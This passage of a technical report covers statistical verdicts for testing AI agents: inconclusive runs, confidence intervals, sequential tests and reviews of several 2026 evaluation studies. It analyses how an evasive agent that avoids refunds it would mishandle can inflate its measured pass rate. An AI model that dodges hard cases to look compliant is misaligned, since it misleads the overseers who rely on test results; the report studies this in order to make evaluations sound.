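R3 is an absolute requirement, so a single confirmed fail disproves conformance no matter how many runs are inconclusive. Suppose the shop relaxes it and requires the agent to tell the customer about at least 90% of payment errors. The laboratory tests 100 different requests, running each one once. In 60 runs the agent tells the customer about the error, in 5 it doesn't, and in 35 it never calls the payment tool.

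Calamé applies an overwriting rule like TTCN-3's to a whole test suite. The rule is as unsuitable here as it was for R2, because the 5 fails would make the whole set fail, and even without them, a single inconclusive run would make the set inconclusive.

If the laboratory drops the 35 runs, the pass rate is 60/65, or 92%, and the agent meets the requirement. If the agent would have handled every one of the 35 badly, the rate over all the requests would be 60%. If it would have handled them all well, the rate would be 95%. In general,

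pass rate = (60 + 35q) / 100,

where q is the share of the 35 runs that would have passed if the payment error had occurred. Dropping them amounts to assuming that q is 92%, the same as in the other runs. The agent reaches 90% only if q is at least 86%. None of these figures allows for chance in the choice of requests, which makes the true rate more uncertain still.

Dropping inconclusive runs is justified when a run's chance of reaching the test purpose is unrelated to whether the agent would pass. For example, the laboratory might program its payment tool to report an error in a random 65% of conversations and work normally in the rest. Which runs are inconclusive then doesn't depend on the agent's skill, so dropping them leaves fewer runs but doesn't favour passes or fails.

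It is much harder to justify when the agent's own choices make the runs inconclusive. Perhaps all 35 customers paid with two cards, which confused the agent, so it sent replacements. If it would have explained the payment error properly to only 10 of them, the rate over all 100 requests would be 70%.

Even then, 92% is the right answer to the narrower question of how often the agent tells the customer when an error actually occurs. Customers will experience that rate as long as the agent keeps avoiding two-card refunds. But if the shop later tells it to attempt those refunds too, the number of customers left uninformed will rise from 5 to 30 in the same 100 conversations, even though the agent is no worse at explaining errors. The laboratory should therefore say which of the two rates it is reporting.

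Dropping can also make a more evasive agent look better:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 85 | 60 |
| Fail | 10 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 5 | 35 |
| Pass rate without inconclusive runs | 89% | 92% |
| Possible range over all 100 requests | 85% to 90% | 60% to 95% |

With the inconclusive runs dropped, the new version appears to have crossed the 90% threshold. It may have improved, or it may attempt fewer of the refunds it would get wrong.

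The problem can also affect evaluations of judges. The study by Lin and colleagues reported 78% accuracy for verdicts on the banking agent's functional tests, but it counted inconclusive runs in the total and never as correct. Without those runs, the accuracy would be about 96%.

A requirement without a condition leaves less room for inconclusive runs. Under R2, for example, if an agent asks questions until an eligible customer gives up, it hasn't resolved the request, and the laboratory should count the run as wrong.

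### Reducing the number of inconclusive runs

The laboratory can guarantee the precondition by starting each run right after the payment error. It takes a conversation that leads up to a refund call, adds the tool's error message, and lets the agent write the next reply. Every run then exercises R3. Replaying only the customer's messages is less reliable because the agent may answer differently. AgentEval uses the customer's messages to steer its boundary tests towards the right point, but 5% to 12% of those runs were still inconclusive.

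Forcing also lets the laboratory estimate q by rerunning the 35 requests with the payment error already in place and counting how many pass. But the agent then has to continue a conversation it didn't write and might never have produced. If it never attempts two-card refunds in practice, its failures in these forced runs don't affect any current customers, though they are a warning of what would happen if the shop changed the agent's instructions.

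Another option is to repeat an inconclusive run up to a fixed number of times. If each attempt has an independent 65% chance of reaching the payment tool, only about 4% of requests will still be inconclusive after three attempts. But if the agent always sends a replacement for the same 35 requests, repetition won't settle any of them. If the laboratory repeats only inconclusive runs and records every attempt, repetition doesn't hide violations the way retrying a failed run until it passes would. But it doesn't remove the bias, because the agent still determines which runs include a refund attempt.

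If some runs remain inconclusive, the laboratory can report the range of possible pass rates. This requires no assumption about q, and the width of the range equals the share of inconclusive runs. With 5% inconclusive, the range is narrow enough to be useful. With 35%, it extends from 60% to 95%, so the laboratory can't tell whether the agent meets a 90% requirement. If the whole range were above 90%, the inconclusive runs couldn't change the result for these requests.

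Finally, the shop can add a separate requirement that the agent reach the payment tool. For example, the agent might have to attempt a refund in at least 90% of eligible conversations where the customer asks for one. If all 100 test requests were eligible, the agent attempted a refund in only 65% of them, well below the target. With this requirement, the agent could no longer gain by avoiding difficult refunds. This is close to Baumgarten's proposal to give every run two verdicts.

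The new requirement is appropriate only if the shop wants the agent to attempt those refunds. If a replacement is just as good, the requirement would penalize the agent for an acceptable choice. Baumgarten suggested that a test purpose could require one permitted alternative when the implementation controls the choice, but not when circumstances such as a temporary lack of resources force an exception. Similarly, the shop should leave out conversations in which the agent couldn't attempt a refund because the order database was down.

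## How many runs justify a pass, a fail or no decision?

Suppose the shop's agent resolves 97 of 100 eligible requests correctly. R2 requires a success rate of at least 95%, but the agent's true rate could be 93% and the laboratory could have been lucky. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of possible rates. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. Here, an exact 95% interval extends from 91.5% to 99.4%. It includes rates both below and above the 95% requirement, so the result supports neither a pass nor a fail.

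### The interval rule

For a rate requirement with a threshold θ, the laboratory can turn the interval into a verdict on the whole set of runs:

- pass if the whole interval is at or above θ
- fail if the whole interval is below θ
- undecided if the interval includes rates on both sides of θ

The exact interval goes back to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, explains that its limits come from hypothesis tests. The lower limit is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which a result at least as bad would have a probability of 2.5%. For R2, this leads to the following verdicts:

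| Runs | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 successes | 90 to 99 | 89 or fewer |
| 1,000 | 964 or more | 936 to 963 | 935 or fewer |

The rule limits both false passes and false fails. A false pass happens only if the true rate is below 95% and the lower limit is at least 95%. The lower limit is then above the true rate, which happens in at most 2.5% of tests. A false fail happens only if the upper limit is below the true rate, which also happens in at most 2.5% of tests.

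In ioco, a sound test suite never fails a conforming implementation, but it can pass every non-conforming one. Unlike such a suite, the interval rule occasionally fails a conforming agent, but it also makes passing by luck unlikely. The drawback is that some results are undecided. An agent with a true success rate of 97% has only a 5% chance of passing with 100 runs, compared with about 88% with 1,000.

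The number of runs needed depends mostly on how far the agent is above the threshold. For R2, the smallest tests that give the agent at least an 80% chance of passing are:

| True success rate | Runs |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 140 |
| 98% | about 310 |
| 97% | about 780 |
| 96% | about 3,400 |

The 2.5% limit applies to the probability that an agent whose true rate is below 95% will pass. The probability that an agent with a pass is bad can be much higher. If a laboratory tested 1,000 agents whose true rates were all slightly below 95%, up to 25 would pass on average, and all of those passes would be wrong.

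### Why approximate intervals are not enough

Many programs calculate intervals with a normal approximation, which replaces the exact probabilities with a bell curve. The simplest version estimates the spread from the observed success rate. If every run succeeds, the estimated spread is zero and the interval contains only 100%, so one successful run would be enough to pass any threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies trained by reinforcement learning, uses exact intervals instead because their guarantee holds for every number of runs and every true success rate.

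The Wilson interval avoids this absurd result, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses it for a three-way verdict, but it is still an approximation. Suppose an agent must succeed in at least 99% of runs and succeeds in 97 of 100. The upper Wilson limit is 98.97%, so the agent fails, but the result should be undecided because the exact upper limit is 99.38%.

An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% conforms, but it has a 7.9% chance of at least three failures in 100 runs. The Wilson rule would fail it in those cases, which is more than three times the stated error rate of 2.5%. Exact intervals can be too cautious because the number of successes is always a whole number. Their real error rate is often well below the limit, and they leave some results undecided that a less cautious method would settle.

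### Plans that allow no failures or one

If the laboratory only wants to know whether it can give a pass, it can use a one-sided limit and allow a 5% chance of a false pass. The simplest plan is to do n runs and pass the agent if none fails. An agent with a true success rate of θ gets through with probability θ^n, so the plan needs

θ^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log θ.

For "at least 95%", n is 59, and for "at least 99%" it is 299. If the plan allows one failure, it needs

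θ^n + n(1 − θ)θ^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

The second term is the probability of exactly one failure. The table gives the smallest n for several plans.

| Requirement | No failures | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

One failure therefore raises the number of runs needed to pass R2 from 59 to 93, but it doesn't disprove conformance. An agent that succeeds in 58 of 59 runs has an observed success rate of 98.3%, and its verdict should be "undecided".

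The threshold and the confidence level are easy to confuse. The calculations in Collins's report show that 29 clean runs are needed to demonstrate 90% reliability with 95% confidence, but the report's opening summary swaps the two percentages. Demonstrating 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 clean runs.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but good agents often don't pass it. With 59 runs, an agent whose true success rate is 99% passes only 55% of the time. With 93 runs and one failure allowed, the same agent passes 76% of the time.

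When the pass threshold is very high, even a test with no failures is weak evidence for a pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers test sets of harmful requests, in which a failure is a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. To support a harm rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a laboratory needs 2,995 runs with no harmful answers, which is more than the number of prompts in the largest set the paper reviews.

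If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating AI systems, an evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, giving an upper limit of 13.9%. The result passed because the study had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, but it would not have passed with a tolerance of 10%.

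### Adding runs after a failure

The calculations above assume that the laboratory chooses n before it sees any results. Suppose it plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and adds 34 more to reach the 93 that allow one failure. Either plan alone limits false passes to 5%, but combining them gives the agent two chances to pass. If the agent's true success rate is just below 95%, it passes the first plan 4.9% of the time and passes after the extension another 2.6% of the time, for a total of 7.5%.

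A further extension to 124 runs, with two failures allowed, brings the total to 9.3%. If the laboratory sets no limit on extensions, an agent just below the threshold is almost certain to pass eventually.

Starting again is worse, because if the laboratory discards each set that contains a failure and does another 59 runs, the same agent has a 22% chance of passing within five sets. A report that described only the successful set would look like the report of an ordinary zero-failure test.

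The laboratory can do a second round of testing if the original plan includes one. ISO 28596, a standard on two-stage sampling from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), works this way. The inspector accepts if the first sample contains no faulty items, rejects if it contains too many, and otherwise draws a second sample.

A similar plan for R2 could begin with 70 runs. If all succeed, the agent passes. If exactly one fails, the laboratory does another 30 and passes the agent if all of those succeed. An agent at the threshold gets through with probability

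0.95^70 + 70 × 0.05 × 0.95^69 × 0.95^30 = 4.9%.

The plan takes 11 more runs than the zero-failure plan when no run fails, and seven more than the one-failure plan when one run fails. The laboratory can stop at 70 runs if none fail, and the system can still pass after one failure if testing continues. Two failures would leave the result undecided, though an inspector who must accept or reject would have to reject.

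### Near the limit: ISO 10576-1

The interval rule is also established in conformity assessment outside software. ISO 10576-1, *Statistical methods — Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* (ISO, 2003), applies to any measurable property with a limit, such as the amount of sulfur in crude oil or the share of apples infected with pests. ISO published a revised edition in 2022 as ISO 10576, with the same title.

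An inspector may declare conformity only if the whole uncertainty interval is within the permitted values, and non-conformity only if the whole interval is outside them. If the interval still includes the limit at the end of the assessment, the result is "inconclusive" under the standard but "undecided" in the terms used here, because every run may have exercised the test purpose.

The standard recommends testing in two stages. The inspector measures once, and measures again only if the first interval includes the limit. The inspector then combines the two results and applies the rule again. For R2, each stage could be 100 runs, with an exact 95% interval calculated after each. The agent passes after the first stage if it has no failures, and after the second if it has at most three failures in all 200 runs.

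| True success rate | Chance of a pass with one stage | Chance of a pass with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 45% |
| Just below 95% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

The second stage more than triples the good agent's chance of passing, while false passes remain rare. The standard describes this trade-off and includes a one-stage procedure for anyone who can't accept the extra risk. With larger stages, the risk of a false pass could exceed 2.5%, but never 5%, because there are only two chances to pass.

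The standard also advises inspectors to check that the two stages gave consistent results. If the agent succeeded in 98 of the first 100 runs and only 80 of the second 100, the combined rate of 89% might not reflect how the agent performed in either stage.

The standard also advises setting the limit without any allowance for measurement uncertainty. The shop should therefore not raise R2's threshold to 97%, even if it expects a small test. The interval already allows for the uncertainty, and a higher threshold would change what the agent has to achieve. The standard gives no rules for what to do after an inconclusive result, so the shop has to decide beforehand whether it would launch the agent, pay for more runs or keep the old version.

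### Stopping early

A laboratory that watches results as they come in may want to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes how companies do this with online experiments, often using methods that assume a fixed sample size. Stopping early with such methods greatly increases the rate of false findings. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a valid alternative in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two possible success rates explain the results so far.

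For R2, the laboratory could compare success rates of 99% and 95%. It would start with a score of 1, then multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each success and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each failure. The agent would pass when the score reached 20.

If the agent's true rate is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. At lower rates it shrinks on average. Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, implies that in either case the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The laboratory can therefore check the score after every run without raising the risk of a false pass above 5%.

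Suppose the first 29 runs succeed, the 30th fails, and all later runs succeed:

| Runs completed | Successes | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 29 | 29 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 29 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 112 | 111 | 1 | 19.5 |
| 113 | 112 | 1 | 20.3 |

The agent passes after 113 runs. Without the failure, it would have passed after 73. The fixed plans need 93 and 59 runs, so being able to stop at any time requires 20 extra runs with the failure and 14 without it.

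The laboratory can keep a second score, which compares 90% with 95%, to decide whether to fail the agent. Each failure doubles this score and each success multiplies it by about 0.95. If it reaches 20, the agent fails, with at most a 5% risk of a false fail. If neither score has reached 20 when the budget runs out, the result is undecided.

Wald's original test uses one score with two limits. With a 5% target for each error, the test stops when the score reaches 19 or falls to 1/19. When the test compares 99% with 95%, reaching the lower limit is evidence against 99% but doesn't show that the agent violates R2. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) notes that these limits don't give exactly the intended error rates, because the score usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

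The paper also cites Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with error rates no higher than those of Wald's test needs fewer runs on average when the true rate is either of the two under comparison. For an agent with a true rate of 99%, Wald's test needs roughly 110 runs on average. The smallest fixed plan with the same 5% error targets needs 181 runs and allows four failures.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies a similar score to systems of several agents. The score's error rate stayed at or below 4.71% in all the paper's simulations. The runs don't have to be independent, which helps if one wrong answer makes another more likely. The method only assumes that, under the hypothesis being tested, each run's chance of success is no higher than the threshold, given everything that happened before it.

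### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives the laboratory a new interval after every run. With 95% confidence, all these intervals contain the true rate, however long the test continues. An ordinary 95% interval gives this assurance only for a single number of runs chosen in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this guarantee for all the intervals is equivalent to having the same confidence in the final interval, whatever rule the tester uses to decide from the results when to stop. The laboratory can therefore apply the interval rule after every run and stop at the first pass or fail. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of stopping rule for the rate at which a model's answers violate a constraint.

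*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple way to build such a sequence, which is to divide the permitted error δ among all possible numbers of runs. The interval after n runs gets a share of

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ. The interval extends √(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)) on either side of the observed rate. At 95% confidence, this is 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 runs. An agent with an observed rate of 98% would need about 12,800 runs before the whole interval was above 95%.

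Howard and colleagues construct much narrower confidence sequences, one of which stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary approximate interval over a huge range of sample sizes. The choice of method therefore greatly affects how many runs a test needs, even though both methods allow the laboratory to stop at any time.

A special case is useful when the laboratory will accept no failures. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, test whether further training has made a model less reliable when a question is reworded. After t clean runs, their lower limit at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/t), and a single failure sets it to zero permanently. The limit exceeds 95% after 59 runs and 99% after 299, as in the zero-failure plans, but the tester can stop at any point. Checking the results after every run therefore adds no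 false passes to a zero-failure test, because the extra false passes come from giving the agent another chance after a failure.

### When more evidence weakens a verdict

Hierons requires a good verdict function to be monotonic, meaning that new observations never turn a firm verdict back into an uncertain one. ISO similarly wrote in 2003 that later measurements should not change the status of something already declared conforming.

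The interval rule violates this property if the laboratory recalculates an ordinary interval as runs accumulate. After 59 clean runs, the one-sided lower limit is 95.05% and the agent passes R2. If the 60th run fails, the limit drops to 92.3% and the result is undecided. With enough further failures, the verdict would change to fail. Two testers who shared the same first 59 results would report different verdicts on the same agent if one stopped there and the other stopped at 60.

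A confidence sequence alone doesn't solve this, because a later interval can include rates that an earlier one excluded. The running intersection solves it by keeping only the rates that every interval so far has included, so it can only shrink or stay the same. *Universal Inference* (2019) proves that the running intersection is itself a confidence sequence, since it contains the true rate whenever all the intervals do.

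Once the running intersection is entirely above 95%, it can't drop below 95% again, so a pass can't return to undecided or become a fail. The same is true of Wald's score if the laboratory keeps the pass once the score reaches 20, even if later failures lower it. Intersecting ordinary intervals would not work, because the true rate will sooner or later fall outside one of them.

The running intersection can also become empty. Suppose it is 96% to 99% after the first few thousand runs, and a later interval is 91% to 94%. No success rate is in both. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) treats this as a practical drawback, but notes that its probability is less than α, which is 5% at a 95% confidence level.

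In conformance testing, an empty intersection is a useful warning, like Hierons's verdict "inconsistent". It can result from bad luck, but more likely an assumption failed. The provider may have updated the model, or the payment simulator may have broken partway through. The laboratory should then withdraw the pass, look for the cause and test the current version from the beginning.

The four results fit Hierons's order. Undecided can change to pass or fail, and either of those can change only to inconsistent.

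### Combining many scenarios

The shop may want the agent to reach 95% in each of 50 scenarios, such as damaged items, late parcels and requests in Spanish. Suppose the agent conforms in all of them, but its true rates are so close to the threshold that each scenario has a 2.5% chance of a false fail. If any fail makes the whole suite fail and the laboratory tests each scenario separately, the chance of rejecting this agent is

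1 − 0.975^50 = 72%.

The risk is much lower for an agent that is well above 95% in every scenario. To limit it for all conforming agents, the laboratory can reduce the permitted chance of a false fail in each scenario, as with pioco's test suites. With a limit of 0.05% per scenario, the chance for the whole suite is at most 2.5%, whether or not the results are independent. At 100 runs per scenario, an agent then fails the suite if it has at least 14 failures in any one scenario, instead of 11.

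If a suite passes only when every scenario passes, adding scenarios doesn't raise the 2.5% limit on its chance of a false pass. The suite can pass falsely only if a non-conforming scenario passes. Any particular non-conforming scenario has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and requiring the others to pass too can only lower the suite's chance. Wang and colleagues prove the same for their lower limits. The smallest limit is valid for the worst scenario at the original confidence level, with no correction for the number of scenarios.

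But passing every scenario is very hard. If the agent's true rate is 97% in all 50 scenarios and the laboratory does 1,000 runs in each, the agent has about an 88% chance of passing any one scenario but only about a 0.2% chance of passing them all. The usual overall result for this conforming agent is therefore undecided. The shop can do more runs in each scenario or require 95% only in the few that matter most. R2 concerns the overall rate, so one random sample of requests and one interval are enough to test it.

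Combining passes for separate parts of a system is also risky. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to check the first, and each fails on 5% of requests. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.25%. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents in 18,000 tasks. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. With that much overlap, the shop's two agents would both fail on about 4.7% of requests, so the laboratory has to test the pair as a single implementation.

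## What has happened when three-way verdicts were used on AI systems?

In their study of conversational agents, Lin and colleagues judged runs inconclusive if they never showed the tested behaviour. Other projects in 2026 used that verdict for results too close to a threshold, or for tests whose results changed with the settings. They published enough detail for a reader to recalculate many of their verdicts. Several of these verdicts depend on a choice the tester made, such as which interval to use, where to set the threshold or how to count inconclusive tests.

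### AgentAssay's verdict rules

*AgentAssay* applies the interval rule to repeated runs of one scenario, using Wilson intervals. Its "inconclusive" verdict is what this report calls "undecided". It combines the verdicts for a suite of scenarios as TTCN-3 does, so one fail makes the whole suite fail.

The paper illustrates the rule with an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs and has to reach 85%. The result is undecided after 50 runs and after 100. After 200 runs, with 180 successes, the agent passes. But that pass depends on the type of interval:

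| 95% interval | Range for 180 successes in 200 runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 85.06% to 93.43% | Pass |
| Exact | 84.98% to 93.78% | Undecided |

The paper prints the lower Wilson limit as 85.3%, which makes the pass look safer than it is. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 85% has a 2.55% chance of at least 180 successes, slightly above the 2.5% that the exact interval allows. The difference is tiny, and 181 successes would pass with either interval. However, the paper proves its guarantee for exact intervals and the software uses Wilson intervals, so the proof doesn't cover this pass.

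The paper is also inconsistent about which error α limits. It defines α as the highest acceptable chance of failing an agent that meets the threshold, and β as the highest acceptable chance of passing one that doesn't. But in its soundness theorem, α is the upper limit on the chance of a false pass. β does not appear in the verdict formula, so raising it from 5% to 10% does not change the verdict on a given set of runs.

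The mix-up would be harmless with exact intervals, because an α of 5% limits each kind of error to 2.5%. With Wilson intervals, however, the rate of false fails can exceed that limit. In the earlier example of an agent that must succeed in 99% of runs, a conforming agent received a fail verdict 7.9% of the time, which is more than even the full 5%.

### The verdict on a new version

*AgentAssay* has a separate rule for deciding whether an update has made an agent worse. The user chooses δ, the smallest drop in the success rate that matters. The new version fails if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least δ. It passes if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to detect a drop of δ with probability 1 − β. Any other result is inconclusive.

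Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of runs and the new one in 80%, with δ at ten percentage points, α at 5% and β at 10%. Under the paper's formula, each version needs 215 runs. According to its theorem, the new version should then get a fail verdict at least 90% of the time.

When the true drop is exactly ten points, the new version fails only about half the time, because the observed drop is about as likely to be below ten as above it, and anything below ten can't be a fail. In about 40% of tests, the drop is significant but smaller than ten points, so the verdict is inconclusive. In the remaining 10% or so, the new version passes. The proof gives the detection rate as 90%, even though it also states that the observed drop may reach δ only half the time.

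More runs don't fix this. If the true drop is five points, a large enough test will show beyond reasonable doubt that the agent has got worse, but the verdict will almost certainly still be inconclusive. A developer who takes "inconclusive" to mean that more evidence is needed would keep paying for runs that can't change the verdict. Instead, the software could report that the agent is worse, but by less than the user's limit.

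The framework also offers Wald's sequential test, but a pass from it means less than a pass from the interval rule. With a threshold of 90% and δ set to ten percentage points, Wald's test compares a success rate of 90% with one of 80%. A pass is therefore evidence against a rate of 80%, not evidence that the agent reaches 90%. An agent with a true rate of 85.5% would pass more than half the time, even though it violates the requirement.

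### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

The experiments used five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4) in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. They took 7,605 runs and cost $227.

In the first 5,250 runs, Mistral Large 3 produced 561 tokens per run on average, more than five times as many as Llama 4 Maverick. Phi-4 took almost 13 seconds per run, compared with 0.6 seconds for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are useful for planning a test budget.

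These runs can't show that the verdicts kept the error rate within the chosen limit, as the paper also concludes. To measure how often verdicts are wrong, a researcher needs to test agents whose true success rates are known, preferably close to the threshold, and count the wrong verdicts. The experiments had no such agents, and the results don't include counts of pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts.

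The remaining experiments compared ways of checking for a regression. A fixed test used 100 runs per check, while Wald's test stopped after 22, which is 78% fewer. But the agents succeeded on every run, and an unbroken series of successes always brings Wald's score to its limit after the same number of runs. The reduction therefore follows from the tests' settings and doesn't show how Wald's test handles an agent that sometimes fails.

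The shorter test also supports a weaker conclusion. After 22 clean runs, the exact 95% interval starts at 84.6%, compared with 96.4% after 100 clean runs.

The paper claims that pass/fail testing detected 0% of changes in behaviour and "behavioral fingerprinting" detected 86% (79% elsewhere in the paper). A fingerprint is a list of measurements from a run, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how much it cost. According to the paper, no success rate fell, so the pass/fail tests had no regression to detect. The paper doesn't describe any deliberate change to the agents, so some or all of the changes that fingerprinting detected could be false alarms. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still "in preparation".

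The paper reports a saving of 100% for its full system, which analyses recordings of earlier runs and needs no new runs. This can work for some tests, such as searching old conversations for a forbidden refund. But the paper notes that a new version of an agent has no recordings yet, so a developer who wants to know whether an update broke something still has to run it.

### An undecided benchmark

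*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. The official guideline gives no directive on five of the 142 questions, so Epstein scored those separately from the other 137. Each model answered each question once, and a program compared the answer with a key.

Before testing any model, Epstein decided to apply the interval rule to the leading model's score. An undecided result would mean the benchmark needed more questions.

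In July 2026, the leading model's whole interval was below the threshold, so the verdict was a fail. Epstein then added newer models and revised questions whose wording had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. By October the leader was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, with 127 correct answers out of 137, or 92.7%. Its interval extends from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict is undecided.

Epstein had also changed the threshold. The July plan set it at 90%, and in September, after seeing the results so far, he raised it to 95%. His reason was that an error rate of one in ten is too high for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. With the benchmark's Wilson intervals, the two thresholds give these verdicts:

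| Threshold | Fail | Undecided | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer correct | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer correct | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

Under the higher threshold, a score of 120 would be a fail instead of undecided, and a score of 133 would be undecided instead of a pass. The leader's score of 127 is undecided under both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the verdict. It could have changed the verdict for a different score, and Epstein discloses that a fail would have meant continuing the project.

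The interval rule limits errors only if the threshold doesn't depend on the results. A tester who has seen a score of 133 can get a pass by choosing 90% or avoid one by choosing 95%, so the stated error rate no longer applies. This is true even if there is a good clinical reason for the new threshold. The cleanest solution is to apply the new threshold to a new set of questions.

### One wrong answer key

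An error in the answer key mattered almost as much as the threshold. One question was about how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer, at least 10 years, from a 2017 article, but the minimum in the Australian guideline had dropped to five years in 2020. The program marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight right for giving the outdated one.

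Correcting the key raised the leader's score from 126 to 127. If two of those 127 answers were marked right only because their keys are wrong, the score falls to 125 and the verdict becomes a fail. Before the correction, one such answer would have been enough for a fail. One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and nobody has independently reviewed them.

The verdict here also depends on the choice of interval. A model whose true rate is exactly 95% has about a 4.3% chance of scoring 125 or lower, so a score of 125 would still be inconclusive under an exact interval. It would then take three wrong keys, rather than two, to produce a fail.

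A wrong answer key is a judge error that repeating the question can't reveal, and the interval doesn't account for it. Agreement between models isn't a reliable check either. Most models were right about the rheumatic fever question, but on one billing question, eight of nine gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source.

Epstein points out two further weaknesses in the rule. The leader has the highest of 28 scores, so luck has probably raised its score more than the others. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions. If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%. Checking the verdict repeatedly as questions are added would raise the error rate.

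Epstein also warns that the intervals leave out variation between runs. This is true if only these 137 questions are of interest. One model answered the whole set twice and gave a different result in 8 of 284 comparisons. But if the questions are treated as random draws from a larger population and each model answers each question once, the ordinary interval already includes this variation.

Models could also decline to answer, which raises the same counting problem as inconclusive runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions. Its score is 54.7% if declined questions count as not correct and 68.8% if they are excluded. Epstein reports both figures and uses the lower one for the verdict.

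### A stricter rule for passes than for fails

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) ran twenty tests on Laya, a small model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each listed answer. In eight of the tests, Laya passed only if the whole 95% interval was on the right side of the threshold, but failed if the estimate itself was on the wrong side.

Applied to R2, with 100 runs and exact intervals, this rule would compare with the interval rule as follows:

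| Successes in 100 runs | Interval rule | Khan and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pass | Pass |
| 95 to 99 | Undecided | Inconclusive |
| 90 to 94 | Undecided | Fail |
| 89 or fewer | Fail | Fail |

An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% conforms to R2, but in 100 runs it has a 38% chance of getting 94 or fewer successes and failing. With more runs, the chance that its estimate falls below the threshold rises towards 50%. Even an agent with a true rate of 97% fails about 8% of the time with 100 runs. Under the interval rule, the 95% agent's chance of failing is at most 2.5%.

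This rule makes sense for a buyer who will reject any agent that doesn't look good enough. But a fail no longer shows that the agent violates the requirement, so a developer who receives one can't tell whether the agent is bad or was slightly unlucky.

The looser rule did not change the results for the released version of Laya, which passed 5 tests, failed 8 and had 1 inconclusive result. Seven of the eight failures came from tests that used this rule. In six of those seven, the interval was entirely on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, accuracy with twelve listed answers had to be at least 90% of accuracy with two, but the measured figure was 77%, with an interval from 72% to 82%. In the seventh, a warning that should have appeared in at least 95% of cases never appeared.

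A version of Laya that Khan and colleagues had trained further passed 13 tests, failed 4 and had 3 inconclusive results. An inconclusive result can mean different things. In one such test, extra training on a second task should have changed accuracy on the original task by no more than two points. The estimated change was +1.0, but the interval ran from −2.1 to +4.1, which includes changes both within and beyond that limit, so more test items could settle the question.

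In another case, a stored setting was exactly at the maximum the software accepts. The testers couldn't tell whether this was the best value or whether the limit had cut off a higher one, and more runs of the same test wouldn't help. Another test used no interval and counted any result within 15% of the limit as inconclusive. If a laboratory reports "3 inconclusive" without the reasons, readers can't tell which results are worth pursuing.

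Khan and colleagues were dissatisfied with the verdicts and call the thresholds the weakest part of their first version. They now prioritize a formula that predicts how accuracy falls as the number of listed answers grows. Fitted to questions with up to six answers, it predicted accuracy with seven to twelve answers to within 0.6 percentage points on average. It was off by 5 to 11 points on a mixed set with more than twelve answers. Customers who can't use a verdict because they reject its threshold can still compare the predicted accuracy with a threshold of their own.

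### When the test settings disagree

Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested two world models, which predict how a scene will develop. In each test, the model was given two videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and had to identify the possible one. They ran each of 506 tests under four settings, which changed how many video frames the model received or how much of the video it used as context.

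The runs were deterministic, so answers to the same test differed only because the settings differed. A test with two correct and two wrong answers is inconclusive.

| Correct answers | Verdict | Cosmos 3 Nano | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
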